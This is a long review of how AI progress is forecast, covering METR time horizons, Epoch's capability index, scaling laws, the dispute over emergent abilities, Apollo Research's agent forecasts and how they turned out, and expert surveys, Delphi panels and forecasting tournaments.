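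Epoch AI applied the test to four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. On the first three, a single straight line predicted less accurately than curves that allowed growth to speed up. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A long-range forecast would depend heavily on which curve the forecaster chose.

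On WeirdML V2, the single straight line did best, possibly because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. Another possible reason is that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show a break reliably. The other three series lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

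The cause is also unclear. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the break that Ho and colleagues found. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, dates the start of METR's faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. Epoch dates the start to October. The cause matters for forecasts because an acceleration from one new training method could fade once developers have used up the easy gains.

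### Gaps in the public record

Epoch can build its index without knowing how developers trained their models. But relating capability to training compute requires both figures for the same models, and models with both are scarce. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, audits the public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had set out to forecast capability milestones but found that he could not do so without strong extra assumptions.

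Costa selected 62 systems, of which 35 were open-weight (the developer had published the model's parameters) and 27 were closed. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 35 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR 50% horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. These gaps are not random, because developers choose what to disclose. A relation estimated from the seven complete cases may therefore not hold for the newest models, which matter most to forecasters.

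The evidence also comes mostly from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). A mistake in METR's tasks, or in its figures for how long they take people, could affect all 52 results, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. The percentage depends on what Costa chose to include, though. He selected systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's horizons, and METR's share would be far smaller in a collection like Epoch's, which has 1,324 scores.

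### Linking two versions of a test

Costa also examined what happened when METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. He took seven models that had horizons on both and fitted the line:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, the revision has multiplied every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The estimate of b was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A model one doubling ahead of another on the old suite is therefore about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one, which makes progress across the same models look faster.

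Dividing a doubling time from the old suite by b converts it to the new suite. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite, which converts to 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reported. The ends of the confidence interval give 119 and 162 days. Growth from a 16-hour horizon to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, so this uncertainty alone means the projected wait could be anywhere from about 400 to about 550 days. Plotting old-suite horizons for early models and new-suite horizons for later ones on a single chart mixes the effect of the revision with real progress.

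Seven models are too few to measure b well. With that number, Costa had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Lowering that minimum to 10%, a factor of 2.5, would ordinarily take about six times as many models, or 44, because the error in a fitted slope shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But a larger sample also gives a better estimate of the noise, so 31 models would be enough. A similar calculation for six models that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gives 23.

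These figures assume that the added models have the same noise and spread as the existing ones. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce the number of models needed. METR re-estimated 14 models when it revised its suite, twice as many as Costa used, so part of the shortage may come from his selection. A 10% error in the slope is also tolerable for short forecasts, because it would change a wait of 443 days by about 40 days, much less than the choice of period does.

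Comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro is harder because the slope depends on the units. For the same six models, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using raw percentages, 1.98 using their logarithms, and 0.98, or almost no change, using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

### The equal-units objection

Gregory Lewis believes that this problem affects every measure of AI capability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that researchers can't say progress has sped up without an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but exam scores usually don't form one for ability. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

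The logistic curve sets the size of a unit on the ECI. In the earlier example, the rise from 27% to 50% on one benchmark counts as much as the rise from 88% to 95% on another only because Ho and colleagues chose that curve. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one set of units to the other.

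Lewis accepts that this choice barely changes the overall result. Replacing each model's score with its rank produces almost the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. He worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. If the true shape changes as benchmarks get harder, steady progress could look like acceleration, or vice versa.

Time horizons have a meaningful zero and a familiar unit, but each added hour of human work need not reflect an equal gain in capability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers implausible. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then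 appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

Ho and colleagues found a relation between the two measures that fits this suggestion. In their data, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with estimated capability. A gain of 0.55 units, about a year of steady progress on the index, multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is about three doublings. The linear rise in the ECI chart and the exponential rise in METR's are therefore much the same trend in different units.

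Lewis also suggests that both series accelerate in 2024 because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from that year on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. He calculated that these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite changes in a similar way, from tasks of a few seconds to much longer ones, and its trend steepens at about the time models have finished the short tasks. If the changes in the tests caused both accelerations, the agreement between the two series is weak evidence that progress sped up.

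Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The formula includes a slope for each benchmark so that tests with steeper slopes do not distort the capability estimates, and it may be working as intended. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 fits his explanation and Epoch's equally well. Refitting the index using only older or only newer benchmarks would be a check, but Lewis did not try this because the remaining data might be too sparse to show an acceleration even if one had occurred.

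### Which forecasts need equal units

Many useful forecasts can do without them.

| Forecast | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Next year's best model will outscore this year's | The order of the models |
| A model will complete week-long tasks 80% of the time by 2028 | A fixed threshold |
| Progress in 2027 will be twice as fast as in 2024 | Equal units |
| The next doubling of training compute will bring a smaller gain than the last | Equal units |

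Changing the scale doesn't affect whether a threshold forecast comes true, provided that the models stay in the same order. It can affect the date a forecaster predicts, though, because forecasters usually get the date by extending a line. Suppose that the longest horizon was 1 hour in one year, 4 hours in the next and 16 hours in the third. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale expects it to reach 256 hours two years later, while one who adds 12 hours each year, as in the most recent year, expects that to take 20 years.

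They can settle this without agreeing on what capability is, by fitting each line to the early data and checking its prediction against the later result. From the first two years alone, the logarithmic line would have predicted 16 hours for the third year, and the ordinary line 7. Epoch applied the same test to real data when it compared eight curves. To predict a date, a forecaster needs a scale on which past progress was regular and a reason to expect that regularity to last.

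Similarly, the claim that progress became 90% faster depends on the ECI's units, but the finding that later models scored above a line drawn through earlier ones does not, because a higher score stays higher on any scale that preserves the order. Ho and colleagues found that a line extended from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Lewis's point about the changing mix of benchmarks matters more to forecasters because it could affect even this result. Setting the threshold on a fixed set of tasks avoids the problem until models saturate those tasks.

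Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lewis's essay appears as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, mostly accepted his argument but disagreed about its implications. One wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with him. A second pointed out that even temperature was hard to measure, since thermometers based on different materials agree only at the points where their makers calibrated them. Engineers work out which measurements predict the outcome they care about, and repeatedly check that the relation still holds. The second reader recommended asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

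The organiser of a planned quarterly panel will instead publish the panel's collective probability that AI is close to a defined threshold. Probabilities have a clear scale, but the organiser concedes that the definition of the threshold, like a benchmark, may not capture what people care about.

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because they are closer to what people care about and money has a clear unit. But a trend measured in money can still be unsafe to extend. According to one reply, if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

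## Predicting performance from training compute

Trends in task length and benchmark scores describe past results but don't explain them. Developers can learn more from controlled experiments, in which they train a series of small models in the same way but with different amounts of compute, and measure how performance changes. They then fit a relation between compute and performance, called a scaling law, and use it to predict the result of a much larger training run.

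### How a scaling law works

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers measure its errors with the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A common formula relates loss to compute:

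L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

Here C is training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any amount of compute because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible loss.

| Increase in training compute | Reducible loss that remains |
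|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 10,000 times | 63% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

The small runs have to be very precise, because forecasters must estimate L∞ from them too. Suppose the true law has L∞ = 1.5 and b = 0.05, and runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute give losses of 2.500, 2.391 and 2.294. A formula with L∞ = 0 and an exponent of 0.0186 matches all three to within 0.004. At a million units, however, the true law gives a loss of 2.00 and the other formula gives 1.93. Under the true law, reaching 1.93 would take about 20 times as much compute.

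### Early predictions of GPT-4 and of benchmark scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a highly accurate prediction of this kind. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on in-house code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results.

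Few people care about loss itself, so the company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark. This time it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute, as reducible loss does. Before GPT-4's training ended, the company registered predictions for six groups of problems sorted by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

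This test left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, yet these problems matter most for forecasting new capabilities. Other results were also hard to predict. For example, accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not repeat any of these predictions.

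Outsiders can use the method in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which covers 36 models from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers first estimated each model's loss from its number of parameters and the size of its training set. They then converted this loss into scaled compute, the compute needed to reach it with the best split between parameters and data. The conversion matters because developers often train a small model on extra data to make it cheaper to run, which takes more compute than they need to reach the same loss.

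The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating scaled compute to the average score on MMLU or BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. To backtest the method, they hid the larger models' results and predicted them from the smaller models' results. When they extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the mean error was 6 percentage points. At growth of four to six times a year, the leading developers' compute increases tenfold in about 15 to 20 months.

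Individual tasks were harder to predict than averages. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method also needed at least some of the smaller models to score clearly above zero, because otherwise the curve could begin to rise almost anywhere.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Models' abilities could still change suddenly even if loss falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks, on which models performed at chance level until they reached a certain size.

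Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, explains that accuracy and exact-match scores can jump while the probabilities behind them change smoothly. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, one wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong, and the model has the same probability of getting each token right.

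| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column might think the ability appeared suddenly, even though the model improved steadily on each token.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) turns this argument into a way of forecasting. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is the sum of their losses. If each of these losses falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, then:

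pass rate ≈ exp(−cN^(−α))

This has the same form as the HumanEval formula. To use it, researchers have to measure very low pass rates, which they can do by sampling a model's answers until one is correct. This sampling can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, which scores zero on an ordinary test, from one that succeeds once in 1,000.

Critics object that a smooth metric may measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using the Brier score, where lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, one model always assigns 100% probability to the first option, and another always assigns 25% to each. With squared errors summed over the four options, the first model scores 1.5 and the second 0.75. The second score is much better, but neither model has learned anything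 about the questions.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the same researchers found some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that jumps remain after a change of metric in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

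The choice of metric therefore explains some jumps but probably not all of them. A loss threshold at which an ability appears would help forecasters, since they can predict loss well, but they can locate the threshold only after some model has passed it. A scaling law gives little guidance about an ability that no model has yet measurably shown.

### Apollo Research's comparison of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares six forecasting methods to find which publicly available information best predicts the scores of the leading models. It concerns agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

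Two of the methods go directly from an input *x*, either the logarithm of training compute or the release date, to a benchmark score:

score = σ(*ax* + *b*)

The other four predict a general measure of capability, *z*, and use it to predict the score:

*z* = *cx* + *d*, then score = σ(*ez* + *f*)

One choice for *z* is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Earlier research found that it explains about 80% of that variation. The other choice is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. As in chess, a model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents.

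Combining the two steps gives another S-shaped curve in *x*, so the two approaches differ mainly in the data they use. The researchers could fit the one-step curve only to frontier models, which no earlier or less compute-intensive model had outscored. For the two-step approach, they fitted the line to frontier models but the final curve to all models, which gave them more data.

They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first using all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models in percentage points, a measure of typical error that weights large misses more heavily.

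| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute did in both two-step methods. The researchers suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as growth in compute. The ranking is uncertain because few of the 38 models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months.

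For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They chose this method, which had come second, because almost every leading model has a public Elo rating, whereas many lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They could not have used training compute even if it had predicted better, because developers no longer disclose it for most leading models.

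They forecast performance on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions), and RE-Bench (machine-learning problems). For low capability elicitation, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple harness that provided two command shells and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

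### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores published by the end of 2025. The table lists these scores next to the forecasts, along with the nearest match for the low-elicitation forecast on SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Nearest published result | Main obstacle to comparison |
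|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% | A different simple harness, with models set to reason at length |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | The developer's own harness |
| Cybench, low | 55% | None with a matching harness | |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | 39 of the 40 tasks |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 | Five of the seven tasks |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest. The comparison is reasonably fair because the forecast was for the best public result with any harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 80.9%, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes as the average of five runs on 500 problems without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before answering.

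The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a run in which the benchmark's maintainers gave every model the same simple agent and prompt, and Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. The agent was a different harness from Apollo's, but also a basic one. The forecasts implied that better elicitation would add 33 points, but the two results for Opus 4.5 differ by only about 4. The gap was probably smaller because developers had begun training their models to work as agents, so the models depended less on the software around them.

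Small differences between harnesses still limit the precision of the comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a major upgrade to Epoch's harness and token limits in February 2026 significantly raised the scores of retested models. Epoch also labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors.

On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. The missing task could change the result by a few points at most. There is no suitable result to compare with the low-elicitation forecast. The tracking site TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, exactly as forecast, but does not state the harness. Anthropic reports 60% for the same model.

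The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, even allowing for the two missing tasks. If Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on them, its average over all seven would still have been 0.81. Part of the difference may be due to elicitation, since METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models in the original data.

Apollo Research also forecast that, with high elicitation, models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027). Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a collection of published scores, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, so the forecast was close. With standard elicitation, Apollo expected models to reach 90% in January 2028. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with the maintainers' simple agent by 1 September 2026, 16 months before that date, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

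The forecast date for a 90% score on Cybench with high elicitation was December 2026, and the interval began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on every attempt at the 35 tasks that Anthropic used, according to the summary page *Cybench*. It may not have passed 90% on the full benchmark of 40 tasks, because failing the other five would have lowered its score to 87.5%. The choice of tasks matters, since the same page reports that Opus 4.5 scored 89% on the 35 tasks and 82% on the earlier set of 39.

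Four of the five forecasts for January 2026 can be compared with a result, at least roughly, and three of those four were too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected new ways of using inference compute to make progress faster than they forecast, because almost all their data came from models whose progress depended mainly on pretraining.

### Inference compute and reinforcement learning

A model's score also depends on its inference compute. Claude Opus 4.5 has an "effort" setting, and Anthropic shows that its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified changes with the number of tokens it produces. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Cybench tasks with one attempt at each and 76.5% with ten. If every task had the same 60% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Most of the failures must therefore have come from tasks that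 the model could hardly ever solve.

A one-point gain on a benchmark can be harder to achieve at some scores than at others, so a higher score does not show how well an agent has used additional computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids this problem by rating an agent's results against each other on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of being the better result. Suppose one agent makes ten times as many independent attempts as another identical agent, and each keeps its best result. The best result overall is ten times as likely to come from the first agent, so using ten times the computation this way raises the rating by exactly 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* uses this gain as a reference line. If an agent gains fewer points by spending the same additional computation on one longer attempt, it would do better to make new attempts.

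Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between total training compute and capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Different training methods have different ceilings, so a method that looks better in a small experiment can be worse in a large one. The table shows two invented methods that both start at 20% with B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 100 units, and method Y has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 400 units.

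| Compute for reinforcement learning | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 40% | 32% |
| 1,000 units | 56% | 63% |
| 10,000 units | 60% | 78% |

In the experiments, curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. Such curves help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but outsiders do not have the early results needed to fit them.

Such predictions also work over a much shorter range of compute than predictions of pretraining loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly, but they must eventually diverge because the simpler law has no ceiling and a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding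 and planning because training was noisy. If reinforcement learning compute grew as fast as total training compute has, it would double in about five or six months.

The relation also depends on model size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studies models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but the gains from size levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model initially did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

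Researchers have found more regular patterns in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings for a game-playing agent followed power laws in compute. The researchers used these laws to train a larger agent, which set a record of 54% on the Craftax benchmark. The agent was not a language model, so the result shows only that reinforcement learning can scale predictably under controlled conditions.

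### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60. They can differ because researchers choose different measures of performance or disagree about whether to count better data and later stages of training. The compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 25 months at the low rate and in less than seven months at the high rate.

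Multiplying the saving by the growth of actual compute gives the growth of effective compute, the amount that a developer using the old algorithms would have needed. If actual compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 360. Over three years, it grows by a factor of about 1,700 at the low end and 47 million at the high end. With an exponent of 0.05, 69% of the reducible loss would remain in the first case and 41% in the second. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore matters far more to a three-year forecast than uncertainty about actual compute.

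Forecasters who use release dates don't have to choose a rate, but they assume that compute and algorithms will together keep improving as they have. If investment slowed, their method wouldn't show how much to delay the forecast. A forecast based on compute can include a slowdown explicitly if the forecaster also estimates how much algorithmic progress depends on more compute for experiments.

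## Surveys, panels and tournaments of experts

Where trend lines and scaling laws give little guidance, forecasters can ask experts. Experts can consider evidence that benchmarks don't include, but their answers depend heavily on who takes part and how researchers word the questions.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers with recent papers at leading conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the first round, in which 352 of the 1,634 invited researchers replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

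The main question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two forms of the question. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach certain levels, such as 10% and 50%. In the fixed-years form, they estimate the chance that it will happen within certain numbers of years.

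The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing how that person's probability rises over time. They then average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Other ways of combining the same answers can give quite different results. Suppose three respondents expect the probability to reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years, and each believes the yearly chance stays constant until the event happens. The average curve then reaches 50% after about 25 years, whereas the median of the three answers is 20 years and the mean is about 77.

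| Way of combining the answers | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Take the middle one of the three dates | 20 |
| Average the three curves, as AI Impacts does | 25 |
| Average the three dates | 77 |

The three respondents put the chance after 25 years at about 82%, 58% and 8%. The average is close to 50%, but the third respondent's answer is far below it. The best way to combine such answers is debatable enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on it.

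In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A larger sample would make these dates more precise but would not narrow the gap between them, which reflects what the respondents believe.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. It asks different participants this question, so nobody has to reconcile the two answers. The two groups' dates have been far apart in every round.

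| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues point out several differences between the questions that could help explain the gap. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations comes after questions about particular jobs, and thinking through those examples may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also think of physical work when they read about "occupations" but not when they read about tasks, or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question is only about feasibility.

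In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, only 10 years apart. Respondents expected the wait from the survey date to be about 3.5 times as long for occupations as for tasks at the 10% level, and 3.9 times as long at the 50% level. A fixed delay for adoption cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have added roughly the same number of years at both levels, and the gap was wider at the 50% level. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one feature of the question at a time and assign the versions to respondents at random.

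The forecast date for tasks moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, much less than the gap between the answers to the two questions in any single round. So comparing answers to the same question over time is safer than relying on any one date.

### The fourth survey and its delay

AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

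The 21-month delay matters because opinions in this field change quickly. The date for tasks moved by about 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and by another five years in the 14 months before the fourth survey. The respondents also answered before METR had measured any time horizon of two hours or more. The 2042 date is therefore best read as a record of opinion in late 2024.

Each round also draws a new sample, so a change in the date can reflect different respondents as well as different beliefs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 people who had presented at two machine-learning conferences. The newly contacted respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 result, which on its own would suggest that opinion was stable. But among respondents recontacted from the 2016 survey, the date for high-level machine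 intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. The two groups answered slightly different questions, though, because "human-level" required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks, and "high-level" required every task.

### Delphi studies

In the Delphi method, experts answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, the experts can consider what the others think and why, while anonymity protects them from pressure to conform.

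Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the method in 2020 to draw up a research agenda for AI forecasting. Their experts' highest-priority questions included how to validate forecasts that have not fully resolved, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the various measures of AI performance are.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a more recent survey about risks rather than capabilities. Researchers at MIT ran it in three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as one with over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. When they each named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of sharing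 their reasoning, so their disagreement is less likely to come from not having heard each other's arguments.

The method cannot correct for the choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of the study's participants who named their type of employer worked at universities and 4% (nine people) worked at frontier AI companies. A panel with so few company staff has little access to unpublished results.

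### Tournaments

Survey respondents have little to lose from a careless answer. Tournament organisers score forecasts against what happens, and with the right scoring rule, forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

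Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can affect only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% but reports 60% to attract attention can expect a score 0.09 points worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, combined scored forecasts with debate. Superforecasters and subject experts first made forecasts on their own. They then joined teams, where they wrote down their reasons, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. This design helps to show whether people disagree because some lack facts or arguments that others have, since discussion should then bring their forecasts closer together. The discussion did little to close the gap between experts and superforecasters on the risk from AI.

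The organisers could not yet check forecasts about 2100 against outcomes, so they also asked participants to predict what other skilled forecasters would say. Participants who expect a capable group to come close to the truth have a reason to look for it themselves. But this method also rewards people for guessing conventional opinion. A researcher with private evidence of a breakthrough would score worse by letting it change their prediction, unless the other forecasters had the same evidence.

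### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys through 2028. Mostly the same people answer each time, so researchers can track changes of mind more directly than AI Impacts can. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel launched with 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

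Most questions resolve on an observable result, such as the best score on a benchmark or a published investment figure. For many of them, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For example, when experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist with in 2030, the median middle value was 18% and the median low value was 9%.

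That question also shows how background information can affect answers. The institute told the panelists that AI assisted with about 2% of work hours in late 2024. A later version of the study behind this figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The 18% forecast was therefore nine times the baseline the experts saw, but only about four times the revised one. Experts who had seen the revised figure might have given a higher forecast, or they might still have forecast 18% for other reasons.

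Panelists also explain their answers. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. The institute uses the explanations to work out why some people expect fast progress and others slow progress. In one round, panelists also listed the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and the institute turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next round.

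### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

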